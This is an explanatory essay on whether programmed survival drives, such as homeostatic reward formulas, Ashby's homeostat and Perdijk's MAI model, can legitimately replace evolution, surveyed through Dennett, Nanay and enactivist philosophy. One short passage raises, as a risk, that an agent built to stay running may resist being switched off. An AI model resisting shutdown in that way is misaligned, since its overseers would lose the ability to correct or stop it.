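# Can programmed survival drives stand in for evolution in artificial agents?

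## What evolution gives an organism, and how a designer would program it instead

Survival drives are built-in urges, such as hunger, thirst and the urge to get out of the cold, that move an animal to do what keeps it alive. Animals inherited these drives from their ancestors. Relatives that lacked them tended to die before reproducing. An artificial agent, meaning a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses what to do next, has no such ancestors, so a designer has to program the drives in if the agent is to look after itself. Engineers and theorists have worked on this since the 1940s. They usually give the agent a few internal quantities, such as energy, to keep within limits, and specify the conditions under which it stops permanently.

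Writers disagree about whether programmed survival drives are a fair replacement for evolution. Supporters hold that a designer who programs the basic requirements of survival does what natural selection does, only faster. Some critics answer that values a designer wrote remain the designer's. Others hold that real purposes come only from a history of selection, or that nothing inside a program really dies. A person can also accept all of the engineering and still think that nobody should build such agents.

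### Keeping a body within limits

Homeostasis means keeping internal conditions, such as energy or temperature, within the range in which a system can keep working. Human body temperature, for example, normally stays near 37°C. *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* (Kelkar, 2021) uses this example to connect feeling with regulation. A drop in temperature on a cold winter night moves the body away from its target and feels bad, while putting on a sweater helps reverse the drop and feels good.

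Body temperature is an essential variable, an internal quantity that must stay within limits if the system is to survive. The set point, the value the body returns it to, is different from those limits. A person can spend all day half a degree from the set point without harm, but some temperatures are always fatal. The neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put the fatal point at 45°C. The set point can also move. In a fever, as Kelkar describes it, chemicals from the immune response reach the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that regulates temperature, and raise the set point, so the body heats itself past its normal range.

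The term "essential variable" comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. *Design for a Brain* (1952) uses it to define survival without referring to what an animal feels. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect on him, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies. Essential variables are also linked to one another. If a rat's pulse falls to zero, its breathing will stop and its body will cool to room temperature. To find out which variables are essential, Ashby proposed starting members of a species from many different states and observing which disturbances die away and which grow until the animal has become very different. He conceded that this gives only a rough ranking, with no sharp line between essential variables and the rest. He defined survival as behaviour that takes no essential variable outside its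 limits, a definition that doesn't involve set points.

In 1948 Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine built to show how something with no foresight could keep its variables within limits. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and each unit sent the other three a current in proportion to how far its magnet had swung from the centre. Depending on the connections, a push to one magnet either died away or made the magnets swing further out. When a magnet reached about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved to a new setting, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until a setting brought the magnet back. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations. Ashby compared the machine with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If the pilot is connected to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will keep increasing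 the roll until the plane turns over. A homeostat in its place would increase the roll only until it grew large, and would then change its connections until the plane came level. Ashby also tested a change he had not thought of while building the machine, joining two of the magnets with a glass fibre. The machine settled into connections that kept it stable with the fibre in place, and it became unstable when he removed the fibre.

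The homeostat determined only its own connections. Ashby chose the variables, the central position and the 45-degree limit. He included no condition under which the machine would permanently stop functioning. When a magnet passed its limit, the machine just changed its connections again.

### What selection supplies and what the designer writes

Human body temperature came to be about 37 degrees through evolution, without anyone choosing it. Our ancestors differed slightly in the temperature their bodies maintained, how finely they sensed it and how much a chill bothered them, and they passed on some of these differences. Those whose settings suited the conditions left more offspring, so after enough generations nearly every infant is born with settings that work. Perdijk's Utrecht University master's thesis, *Artificial Reward and Punishment*, describes newborns as having requirements for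 homeostatic safety and the tools to monitor them, both encoded in DNA. Newborns also already feel pain and pleasure. A hungry baby cries, and settles once it has milk, without having been taught that hunger is bad.

A baby has to learn almost everything about where food and warmth come from. Selection works across generations, so it cannot equip an animal with knowledge of where this year's food is. Each animal instead inherits a standard and learns during its own life which actions meet it.

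A set point is of little use without a sensor that tracks the right thing in the surroundings where the animal lives, because an animal acts on what it senses about a meal and cannot wait for digestion to confirm it. Keramati and Gutkin treat taste and smell as an estimate of what food will do to the body, which an animal may owe to evolution or to earlier learning. They use this to explain why food injected straight into a vein does not reward an animal, although it meets the need, while saccharin does, although it meets no need. In one experiment from the 1960s, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but showed no interest in a key that put the same amount directly into their stomachs.

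Keramati and Gutkin note that, in evolutionary terms, staying alive may be only a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. If so, a designer who makes survival an agent's final standard is copying a means to reproduction and treating it as the goal.

The table shows what the designer must write for a very simple agent that forages in a simulated world, alongside body temperature as the animal example.

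| Part | In a mammal | In the simulated forager |
|---|---|---|
| Essential variables | Core temperature, among many others | Two numbers, energy and temperature |
| Set points | About 37°C | Energy 100, temperature 50 |
| Sensors | Nerve cells that respond to heat and cold | A reading of both numbers, and of what a meal contains |
| Valuation rule | Chill feels bad, warmth feels good | Movement towards the set points counts as good, movement away as bad |
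| Effects of the environment on the variables | Cold air draws off heat | Activity uses up energy; a meal adds 40 |
| Death condition | Organs fail when the body is too hot or too cold | The agent stops permanently when energy reaches zero |

The variables, set points, sensors and valuation rule make up the agent's preferences, and the set points and valuation rule together are its survival values. The effects of the environment and the death condition are consequences, which determine what happens to the agent regardless of its preferences. Perdijk, whose thesis models a homeostatic agent under the name Motivated Artificial Intelligence (MAI), divides the objection to programming in the same way, into a complaint about programmed preferences and a complaint about programmed interaction with the world. The two complaints need separate answers. Showing that the forager's liking for energy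 is no more arbitrary than a baby's liking for milk would not show that anything happens to the forager when its energy runs out, beyond a number reaching zero.

The comparison with evolution is also uneven, because selection shaped only preferences, while the designer of a simulation writes both what the agent treats as bad and the bad event itself. For organisms, physics and chemistry already meant that cold air draws off heat and starved cells stop working. A robot's designer has fewer such events to program, because a real battery runs flat on its own.

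Preferences and consequences also have to fit together. When Ashby applied his principle to living things, he saw that an animal must change its behaviour before it reaches the limits of what it can survive. An agent that began to value food only when its energy reached zero would die before it could act on that preference.

An agent does not strictly need a number for "good" and "bad". The agent Kelkar outlines has no explicit reward signal. It stores sequences of events, imprints the helpful ones more strongly and replays them when similar conditions return. A designer still has to enter initial sequences that represent known homeostatic variables, much as genes specify some of these variables in an animal. Kelkar had not built the agent, and most implemented work uses a reward.

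### Drive and reward as numbers

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. In the standard version, the designer decides beforehand what earns a reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) calls why those things are rewarding the major question that the standard theory leaves aside. Keramati and Gutkin proposed an answer in 2014, building on the psychologist Clark Hull's idea from the 1940s that animals learn whatever reduces their needs. Their method computes the reward from the state of the body in two steps.

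Drive is a number measuring how far the essential variables are from their set points:

$$D(H_t)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^*-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the value of variable $i$ at time $t$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, $N$ is the number of variables, and $H_t$ stands for all the values together. The reward for an event is the fall in drive that it brings about:

$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

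If drive rises, the reward is negative and works as a punishment.

The exponents $n$ and $m$ determine how separate needs combine, but papers describe them inconsistently. Keramati and Gutkin write that $m=n=1$ gives Euclidean (straight-line) distance. This is true for one variable, but with two or more it gives the sum of the deviations. Euclidean distance then requires $m=n=2$, as Yoshida and colleagues state, though they swap the two letters, which can confuse readers comparing the papers.

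Keramati and Gutkin choose neither for their account of animals. They require $n>m>1$, because exponents in that range reproduce four known patterns of behaviour. Larger portions are more rewarding. The same portion is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. One unmet need lowers the value of satisfying another, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. Animals also prefer a certain portion to a gamble with the same average. All four patterns hold only below the set point. Because Keramati and Gutkin picked the exponents to produce these patterns, each one alone is weak evidence for the theory, but the theory gains some support from one simple formula producing all four. They describe the set points and exponents as free parameters of an evolutionary process, whereas in an artificial agent the designer sets them.

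The forager uses plain Euclidean distance, which keeps the arithmetic easy. Suppose its energy stands at 60, which is 40 units low, and its temperature at 20, which is 30 units off. Its drive is

$$\sqrt{40^2+30^2}=50.$$

The agent finds a meal worth 40 units of energy. The meal brings energy to its set point, but temperature is still 30 units off, so drive falls from 50 to 30 and the reward is 20. If the agent eats the same meal when energy is already at its set point, the meal pushes energy 40 units too high. Drive then rises from 30 to 50, and the reward is minus 20.

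The value of a meal depends on the agent's state when it eats, so the designer doesn't have to give food a fixed reward, such as 20. This is the main attraction of the method. Yoshida and colleagues say that it frees learning from any reward system defined outside the agent's body. That seems right about the value of the meal but otherwise overstated, because the designer still supplied the set points of 100 and 50 and the rule for combining them.

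If the agent's temperature had been right from the start, its first meal would have earned 40 instead of 20, so being cold halves the value of eating. A half-size meal of 20 earns about 13.9, well over half the reward for a full one, so the agent will take a certain half meal over a coin toss between a full meal and nothing, which is worth 10 on average. A double meal of 80 earns zero, because it leaves energy as far above the set point as it was below. Once energy is at the set point, one surplus meal earns −20 and a second earns about −35. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, a 2021 paper that also defines drive as Euclidean distance, derives this growing penalty for overeating as a general property.

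When only one variable is off, Euclidean distance doesn't make food more valuable to a hungrier agent. If the forager's temperature is right, a meal of 20 earns a reward of 20 whether the forager is 40 units short of energy or 60. With $n=4$ and $m=2$, which satisfies Keramati and Gutkin's condition, the same meal earns 1,200 in the first case and 2,000 in the second, so the hungrier agent values it more. The absolute size of these rewards is arbitrary.

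So far the reward covers single events. A learning agent adds up rewards over time, usually with discounting, which means that it counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which gets the most discounted reward on its way to the set point also keeps its total discounted drive as low as possible. The proof is a short piece of algebra. If each step's delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, the terms rearrange into

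$$\text{total reward}=D_0-(1-\gamma)\times\text{total drive},$$

where $D_0$ is the drive at the start. The starting drive is fixed, so more reward can only mean less drive along the way.

Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the forager starts at a drive of 50. If it eats first and then warms itself, its drive falls to 30 and then to 0, for a total reward of $20+0.9\times30=47$. If it warms itself first, its drive falls to 40 and then to 0, and the total is 46. A reckless route that lets drive climb to 100 before it drops to 0 in one step earns only 40. Without discounting, all three routes earn 50, so the total doesn't reflect the danger of the reckless one. At a drive of 100, with its temperature still 30 off, the forager would have fewer than five units of energy left. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an agent must discount the future for reward-seeking to keep it stable.

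Because the agent adds up reward over time, it can also learn to act before anything is wrong, which a thermostat cannot. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning cue. The rats' temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to heat themselves in advance. A simulated agent with a drive-based reward learned the same response.

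These formulas do not include death. When the forager's energy reaches zero, with its temperature 30 away from its set point, its drive is about 104. Losing the last unit of energy carries a penalty of slightly less than one unit of reward, almost the same as losing the unit before it. The agent stops at zero energy only because the designer wrote a separate line to make it stop. The equivalence proof does not cover death either, because it applies only to paths that end at the set point. A designer who wants death to carry a large penalty, in addition to the discomfort leading up to it, has to add one to the valuation rule.

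Still, the slope may be enough to keep an agent out of extreme states. An animal cannot learn from its own death, so Keramati and Gutkin tested whether an agent with no prior knowledge would avoid such states without having visited them. They started an agent 30 units from its set point and let it move one unit up or down at each trial. In a million trials it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents, run for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. This was an easy test because the agents could always step back towards the set point, which a forager in a famine cannot do.

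### Three questions inside "legitimate"

People who ask whether programmed drives can legitimately replace evolved ones may mean quite different things, and the example of the forager can help distinguish them.

Some people ask whether the drives are really the agent's. A thermostat has the purpose of keeping a room warm only because people make it and use it for that, so this is a derived purpose. An own purpose is one that a thing has regardless of what any maker or user wants from it. A hungry rat seems to have one, since food matters to it whether or not anyone wants anything from the rat. The forager seeks energy because a designer typed in the number 100. Whether that makes its purpose permanently derived is a philosophical question that further observation of its behavior would not settle.

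Experiments can answer, at least in part, whether programmed drives do for an agent what evolution did for animals. Selection left animals with settings that keep them alive through hard winters and in places their ancestors never saw. A researcher can make the forager's food scarce, or change the food, and measure how long the forager survives. The result would not show whether its purposes are its own, because it might do as well as a rat with entirely derived purposes, or starve within the hour only because its designer chose a poor set point.

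Whether it is wise to build such agents depends on the risks they pose to people and on how people might treat them. An agent that works to stay running may resist being switched off. If its low-energy states turned out to be anything like hunger, its own welfare would matter too. Success on the other two questions can therefore count against the project, because a cautious person has more reason to hesitate when the drives belong more fully to the agent and are better at keeping it running.

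## The case that a designer can take evolution's place

Nobody chooses their first drives, yet few people would say that a baby's hunger belongs to someone else. Perdijk rests his defence of programmed survival drives on a comparison with newborns. A master's thesis carries less authority than a published paper, but he puts the argument plainly in about two pages, so it is easy to see where the weight falls. It goes like this:

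1. Humans are not blank slates. The starting values that evolution gave them set learning going and prevent many deaths that pure trial and error would cause.
2. It is unreasonable to expect an artificial agent to learn everything from nothing when no child does, so the designer writes its starting values.
3. There is nothing wrong with this as long as the consequences are real, meaning that an agent which fails to meet the requirements does stop functioning.

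"We have taken the role of millions of years of evolution", Perdijk writes of the designer's part in this.

The comparison with babies is a good reply to the claim that a value from outside can never be an agent's own, because that claim would rule out human hunger too. It does not show that evolution and a designer are interchangeable. They would be if only an agent's starting values mattered, and not how it got them, but Perdijk gives no separate argument for that. He relies on the condition that the consequences be real, and his own design illustrates how demanding that condition is.

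### How MAI would work

Perdijk neither built nor tested MAI, and he calls the model incomplete. It is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, and it regulates a single essential variable, energy. He chose energy because a computer already depends on electricity.

MAI's energy target is a range, from 7 to 8 arbitrary units, instead of a single set point. An automatic process drains its energy over time, so it cannot stay in the range by doing nothing. Its death condition depends on a counter that rises while energy is outside the range and slowly falls while energy is inside it, imitating damage and repair. If MAI stays outside the range for too long, the counter shuts it down.

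Perdijk first gives MAI two sensors, one that fires when energy is too low and one that fires when it is too high. Neither fires when energy is within range, because on his reading of the biology, organisms receive signals of threat and change but none that all is well. Two sensors are too few. If an action raises energy from 5.1 to 6.5, the low sensor fires both before and after, so MAI gets no signal that the action helped. Perdijk therefore replaces the low sensor with five, which fire below 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units. Two of them fire at 5.1 and only one at 6.5. A part of the network called the Arbiter compares the sensors firing now with those firing a moment earlier and counts this change as an improvement. A fall to 4.5 would have set off a third sensor and counted as a worsening. A rise from 5.1 to 5.8 would still leave the same two sensors firing, and detecting it would require more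 closely spaced sensors.

The Arbiter sends its evaluation to the Value-assigner, which broadcasts a reward signal to the whole network. Only the connections that MAI has just used respond to the signal. A good result strengthens the connections that favour the action, and a bad result strengthens those that inhibit it, so MAI becomes more or less likely to repeat the action when energy is next out of range. The reward depends on how many alarms have stopped or started, so it is a coarse version of the fall in drive that Keramati and Gutkin use.

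Perdijk considers the objection that MAI would be nothing new, since ordinary computers already monitor their own temperature and slow down or switch off to prevent damage. He answers that the temperature monitor is a separate program that controls only the processor, the fan and the power switch, while MAI associates everything it does with the effect on its energy. That is a real difference, because a laptop never learns to avoid the tasks that overheat it. Perdijk claims little more for MAI. He doubts that it would feel anything, and he answers "No, not really" when he asks whether it is a true artificial intelligence.

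In the simulated version, which he proposes to start with, the designer sets a single range, 7 to 8, as both the energy level MAI seeks and the one the counter uses. This matters for his argument because MAI cannot want the wrong amount of energy when the designer has defined the right amount as the amount it wants. An animal can want the wrong amount of food, although selection has kept most appetites suited to the body. A robot's appetite would suit its battery only if the designer got the numbers right.

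Perdijk comes close to this problem when he imagines a hardware change that moves the ideal range to between 6 and 7. The old sensors would then signal a problem at 6.5, even though nothing was wrong, and MAI would learn the wrong lessons from whatever it did next. He includes spare units that could hold a new target but no mechanism for setting them. In a population of animals, selection would adjust the settings over generations, but MAI would need its designer to change them. Perdijk's designer therefore replaces evolution as the source of the settings but not as the means of correcting them.

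### Breeding is not programming

Someone might still object that the consequences are fake because a programmer wrote them too. Perdijk replies that a robot with a real battery would face real consequences, and that even in a simulation the program really stops. He also points to Dutch dairy cows, which give far more milk than would help them in the wild and would probably die out quickly without people. Farmers produced them by breeding from the cows that gave the most milk and sending others to slaughter. People also made dogs more submissive towards humans. Perdijk concludes that a designer who gives MAI survival values and death conditions does nothing fundamentally different.

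This is a good answer about consequences, which can be real even when they result from human wishes. For example, a cow slaughtered for giving too little milk really dies, even though its milk yield mattered only because farmers wanted milk.

The comparison with breeding is a weaker defence of writing the values directly. Over many generations, breeders chose among animals that already differed from one another, rather than writing the animals' preferences. The animals they started from already had hunger and fear. A critic who thinks only a history of selection gives a trait its function can accept everything Perdijk says about cows and dogs and still reject MAI. To copy the farmers, a designer would make many versions of MAI with different target ranges, run them all, discard those that shut down early and make slightly altered copies of the rest. Selection would then set the range, in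 an environment the designer had chosen. Perdijk instead picked the range himself, and says he did so arbitrarily.

High yield is also not something a cow wants. Perdijk grants that milk production has little to do with the brain or behaviour, so he brings in dogs. They suit his purpose better because a dog's attachment to people is a preference that human choices helped to create, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it the breeder's attachment instead of the dog's.

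Perdijk could use a hypothetical case to narrow the gap between breeding and programming. Suppose a geneticist edits a wolf embryo so that it grows up as friendly as a dog. The geneticist would have written this friendliness directly, and it would have no history of selection, at least in wolves. Yet it would be odd to say that the dog's friendliness is its own while the wolf's belongs to the geneticist. But nearly everything else about the wolf would still come from evolution, including its capacity to be friendly at all, whereas in MAI the designer has to write everything.

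### Making mathematics a matter of survival

Perdijk also says that a designer who wants MAI to enjoy finding quicker ways of solving mathematical problems can make doing so part of its survival conditions. For example, the counter might rise whenever MAI goes too long without finding a shorter solution.

Failure would then shut MAI down for good, so the case meets Perdijk's condition that the consequences be real. But almost any other case would meet it too, since a designer could make survival depend on selling shoes or flattering the designer. Perdijk chose energy because running low stops a computer even if nobody writes a rule about it, whereas a shortage of mathematics does nothing until somebody writes one. His argument began with a designer who tells the agent about needs it already has, as evolution did for the baby. Here the designer invents the need, so the comparison with the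 baby no longer helps his argument.

Perdijk might point out that milk yield had nothing to do with a cow's survival either, until farmers made it matter. But the farmers did this from outside, by deciding which cows to feed and which to kill, without changing what a cow's body needs. A designer could do the same with mathematics by recharging MAI whenever it solved a problem. Energy would remain the essential variable, and mathematics would matter to MAI as a way of getting it. An inborn liking for mathematics would then resemble a taste for sweetness, a built-in sign that energy is on its way. Perdijk suggests something of the kind in a later chapter, where an AI that already likes apples learns new tasks by earning them. He would have done better to use that idea here, because it keeps the link between what the agent values and what keeps it running.

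### The vending machine and the sleeper's robot

Perdijk's comparison between a designer and evolution resembles a more famous one by the American philosopher Dennett (1988). In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett asks whether anything people make could have thoughts and goals in the sense that people do. His subject is intentionality, the way a thought or sign is about something, and he thinks that what an internal state means depends on what the state is for.

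He begins with the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine, which he calls a two-bitser. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector enters a certain state and the machine accepts the coin. A worthless metal disc sometimes produces the same state, and people call this a mistake. But the detector responds to any disc of a certain weight, size and metal. It counts as a detector of quarters, and accepting the worthless disc counts as an error, only because its makers and owners want quarters.

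Dennett then imagines the detector being sent to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and vending machines can't tell the two apart. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise picks the detector for its ability to recognise quarter-balboas, then accepting one is correct from the first coin and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the detector has changed. If the detector arrives in Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though the detector may acquire its new function as soon as someone sees a use for it.

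The philosophers Dennett argues against, including Jerry Fodor and John Searle, accepted this. They held that the detector's purpose is merely derived, whereas human thoughts mean what they mean regardless of how anyone interprets or uses them. Dennett thinks this difference is an illusion, and he tells a story to challenge it.

Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years, and you can't rely on distant descendants to care. You could put it in a well-chosen fixed place, like a plant growing where there is water and sunlight, but then you couldn't escape if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot that carries the capsule, finds energy and moves away from danger. Since you will be unconscious, the robot must make its own plans. Other sleepers may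 have built robots too, so yours must compete with theirs for supplies and work out when an alliance would help. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century. Despite your best efforts, some may be foolish or even suicidal. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you and take up some other mission.

If an artefact can have only derived purposes, then all the robot's planning gets its purpose from the sleeper. Dennett answers that humans are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines for their genes, which cannot act quickly or knowledgeably for themselves. The genes correspond to the sleeper, and the human body to the robot. People can pursue goals that do nothing for their genes, but the robot can also neglect the sleeper. If the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to protect something else,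 human purposes are derived for the same reason.

Dennett then corrects this picture by noting that genes cannot design anything. They benefit from the design, but natural selection produces it, without foresight. He concludes that human intentionality is real but derived, just like that of robots, and even of books and maps. If anything has intentionality that comes from no further source, he writes, "the intentionality of natural selection deserves the honor."

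Dennett puts humans and machines on a par by arguing that human purposes are derived too. Perdijk wants to show that MAI's interactions would have a meaning for MAI itself, and Dennett's argument cannot show this, because it puts MAI in the same class as the coin detector and the map. On Dennett's view, set points and a death condition would make an agent more sophisticated without changing the kind of purposes it had. Perdijk can still use the argument against critics who dismiss MAI's values because they came from a maker, since those critics would have to explain why natural selection doesn't count as a maker.

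An obvious explanation is that natural selection doesn't want anything. If a purpose is derived only when it depends on what some maker or user wants, then the robot's purposes are derived from the sleeper's wishes, and human purposes depend on nobody's. Dennett sees the difficulty and asks how something literal could rest on something metaphorical. He answers that natural selection can favour a design for one of its effects over another without representing either. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. The franchise-holder similarly kept the detector for one of its abilities. Whether this answer is enough depends on whether the franchise-holder's wish for quarter-balboas mattered, or only the fact that the detector got its place because it could recognise them. Dennett thinks only the latter mattered, and his two examples fit that view but don't prove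 it.

Fred Dretske, another of Dennett's opponents, offered a compromise. He thought that an artefact could acquire intentionality of its own by learning, though it could not have any when first made. On this view, MAI would have intentionality of its own in its record of which actions restore energy, but not in its target range. Dennett borrows Fodor's objection that nobody can say when learning ends and a state's meaning becomes fixed. He also describes the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has had time to learn anything. The behaviour plainly serves a purpose that the chick does not understand. If trial and error within one lifetime can give a state its meaning, Dennett argues, so can trial and error among the animal's ancestors. Perdijk needs a similar argument for his own comparison, because a baby's hunger is unlearned and Dretske's rule would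 treat it the same way as MAI's target range.

### Does natural selection design us as a programmer designs a program?

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, the philosopher Nanay (2006) replied that Dennett had misunderstood how natural selection works. For the two cases to be alike, natural selection must explain human intentionality the way a programmer's design explains a computer's. Nanay gave two reasons to doubt that it does.

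The first comes from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who argued that selection only eliminates. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait, which she passes on to her offspring. Her brother lacks the trait and dies. The mutation and the inheritance explain why her offspring have the trait, and her brother's death seems to have nothing to do with it. Nanay mentions several replies, including Karen Neander's view that selection does explain traits when its effects build up over generations, and an earlier reply of his own for cases where resources are limited. In 2006, Nanay objects only that Dennett relies on a disputed claim.

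Dennett can probably accept that. A complex organ such as the eye takes many mutations. Selection makes the early ones common, so a later one is far more likely to appear in an animal that can benefit from it. Where food is scarce, the uncle's death may also determine whether the offspring exists.

Nanay's second reason would stand even if Sober were wrong. It is not enough for selection to be part of the explanation. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. A designer's contribution is much greater. If someone designs a corkscrew to open wine bottles, that alone makes opening bottles its function, even if nobody ever manages to use it. A programmer can give a program its function in the same way.

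Selection, Nanay argues, cannot settle a function by itself. Selection favoured your ancestors' hearts because they pumped blood. To conclude that your own heart is for pumping blood, one must first know that it is the same type of thing as theirs, and he finds no satisfactory way of saying what makes it so:

- If hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation assumes the function it was meant to explain.
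- Shape and structure do not work, because a fish's heart differs greatly from a crocodile's, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Descent groups too much together. An eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of some ancient amphibian, and a wing is not a foreleg.

Counting only recent ancestors makes the explanation circular, because deciding which ancestors are recent enough requires asking what the trait is for. The amphibian's eyes seem to be the same type of trait as the eagle's, although they are just as old as the amphibian's forelegs. The difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same job but began to favour forelimbs for a new one. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which a human's is not, but adds that this does not show that computers cannot think.

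Dennett's chapter long predates this criticism, but it suggests a reply. He would deny that a designer settles a function as firmly as Nanay supposes. In one of his examples, someone clearly intends to make a pocket watch but produces a hopeless watch that is a superb paperweight. Even if we insist that it is really a watch, we can learn little from the maker's intention about what it will be good for. Dennett also would not worry that nobody can say without circularity when a foreleg became a wing. He holds that there is no deeper fact about whether the panda's "thumb", which began as a wrist bone, is really a thumb or a wrist bone. On this view, neither a designer nor natural selection fixes a function once and for all, so the two cases are alike.

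The reply has trouble with artefacts that have never been used. A corkscrew that has always been in a drawer still seems to be for opening bottles, and it is hard to see what could make it so except its maker's intention. Nanay looks right about new artefacts, which have no other history to appeal to. But Dennett's Panamanian detector shows that a maker's intention can later stop determining what an artefact is for, so it is a poor guide after years of other use. When MAI was first switched on, its energy sensors would be for whatever its designer meant them for. That intention might no longer determine their function after MAI had run for a long time in surroundings its designer never thought of.

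Nanay himself suggests a different defence of thinking machines, which is to deny that their intentionality is derived. In 2006 he thought this increasingly promising, because some systems had acquired impressive abilities without built-in routines for them. MAI would only partly qualify, because its designer would not have specified which actions restore its energy but did specify that it should keep that energy between 7 and 8.

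## The objection that the values belong to the designer, not the agent

Many critics think the forager's purposes belong to its designer simply because the designer wrote its set points. The fullest version of this objection comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science. Enactivists hold that an organism makes some things in the world significant through what it does there, rather than passively forming a picture of a ready-made world. They agree that a programmed robot's values belong to its designer, but their reason has little to do with who wrote the values, and it counts against evolution as well.

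### How glucose comes to matter to a bacterium

In the 1960s the philosopher Hans Jonas described a basic difference between organisms and machines. A machine can exist without doing anything, so a toaster left in a cupboard for a year is still a toaster. An organism falls apart if it stops all activity, because it has to keep taking in matter and energy and rebuilding itself from them. Jonas called this "needful freedom", because an organism doesn't depend on any particular atoms but always needs new ones.

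The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this process autopoiesis, or self-production. A self-producing system continually makes and repairs its own parts and boundary. In the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, the membrane holds the cell's chemicals together, and reactions among those chemicals produce the material that repairs the membrane.

An organism is also precarious, meaning its parts would decay if its own activity did not keep renewing them. This is different from being fragile, as a wine glass is. The glass breaks easily but will last for centuries if left alone. A bacterium's membrane would soon decay without the rest of the bacterium, even if nothing disturbed it.

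In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) turn these ideas into a definition of autonomy. They reserve the word for a set of processes that actively produces and maintains its own identity under precarious conditions, whereas roboticists often use it for a machine that moves around without a cable or recharges itself. The processes must form a closed network, in which each depends on at least one of the others, though they may also depend on outside things such as food. Some loops of chemical reactions are closed in this way, because each reaction produces what another needs. A cell also has a physical body that it has built and can act with, and Di Paolo and Iizuka accept that their definition may need refining to capture this.

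In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela used self-production to argue that organisms have purposes of their own, as Jonas had thought. Their reasoning is roughly that a bacterium will cease to exist unless its own activity keeps it going. Glucose helps it keep going and poison stops it, so glucose is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, by a standard that exists only because the bacterium does. Nobody had to supply that standard, and it would apply even if bacteria were of no use to anyone.

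By this standard alone, a bacterium is simply alive or dead. In 2005 Di Paolo argued that an organism also needs adaptivity to treat some situations as better or worse than others. An adaptive system can distinguish changes that bring it closer to the limit of what it can survive from changes that take it further away, and it can act in time to reverse a dangerous change. A bacterium that swims towards more glucose while it still has enough to live on is adaptive in this sense.

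A designer can program something very like adaptivity. The forager's reward turns negative whenever its drive rises, well before anything fatal happens. But enactivists argue that it lacks the self-production and precariousness that would make a fall in energy bad for the forager itself, not just according to a formula.

The weakest step in this reasoning is from "glucose keeps the bacterium going" to "glucose matters to the bacterium". Immanuel Kant thought that people cannot help seeing organisms as having purposes, but he treated this as a convenient way of talking about poorly understood physical events. Jonas replied that humans are organisms themselves, so they know what it is for a living thing to have concerns. Di Paolo and Iizuka side with Jonas, though they acknowledge that they assume the autonomy of living things without proving it. Jonas's reply is good evidence that some organisms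 have concerns. But every organism whose experience anyone knows firsthand has a brain, so his reply cannot show that self-production is enough for having concerns without a brain. A bacterium would be the test case, but nobody knows what, if anything, it would be like for something to matter to a bacterium.

### Why evolution cannot supply it either

Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks what could make a robot's dealings with the world meaningful for the robot. He starts from what gives a cognitive system its identity, which he takes to be autonomy, in the sense of a closed network of processes. The forager's goals play no part in maintaining such an identity. If someone deleted its set points, the program would remain intact but have no goals. A bacterium could not stay alive without its need for energy, because that need is part of how it exists.

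On Di Paolo's account, an organism's concern does not come from natural selection. Di Paolo and Iizuka remark that natural evolution operates on systems that are already autonomous. A population of things must already be keeping themselves alive before some can do it better than others. Selection can therefore explain why a bacterium swims towards glucose so efficiently, but not why running out of glucose is bad for it. On this view, the first living cell had as much at stake as any of its descendants, even though it had no ancestors for selection to act on.

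Perdijk argued that a designer does for MAI what evolution did for a baby, so if the baby's hunger is its own, MAI's energy target can be too. Di Paolo could accept that evolution and a designer are equally good sources of settings and still reject this conclusion. He thinks the baby's hunger is its own because its body will break down without milk, not because of where the hunger came from. When MAI's counter reaches its limit, the program stops, but the computer it was running on is unchanged. Dennett's argument that natural selection is in the same position as a robot's builder doesn't answer this objection either, because it also concerns the source of the settings.

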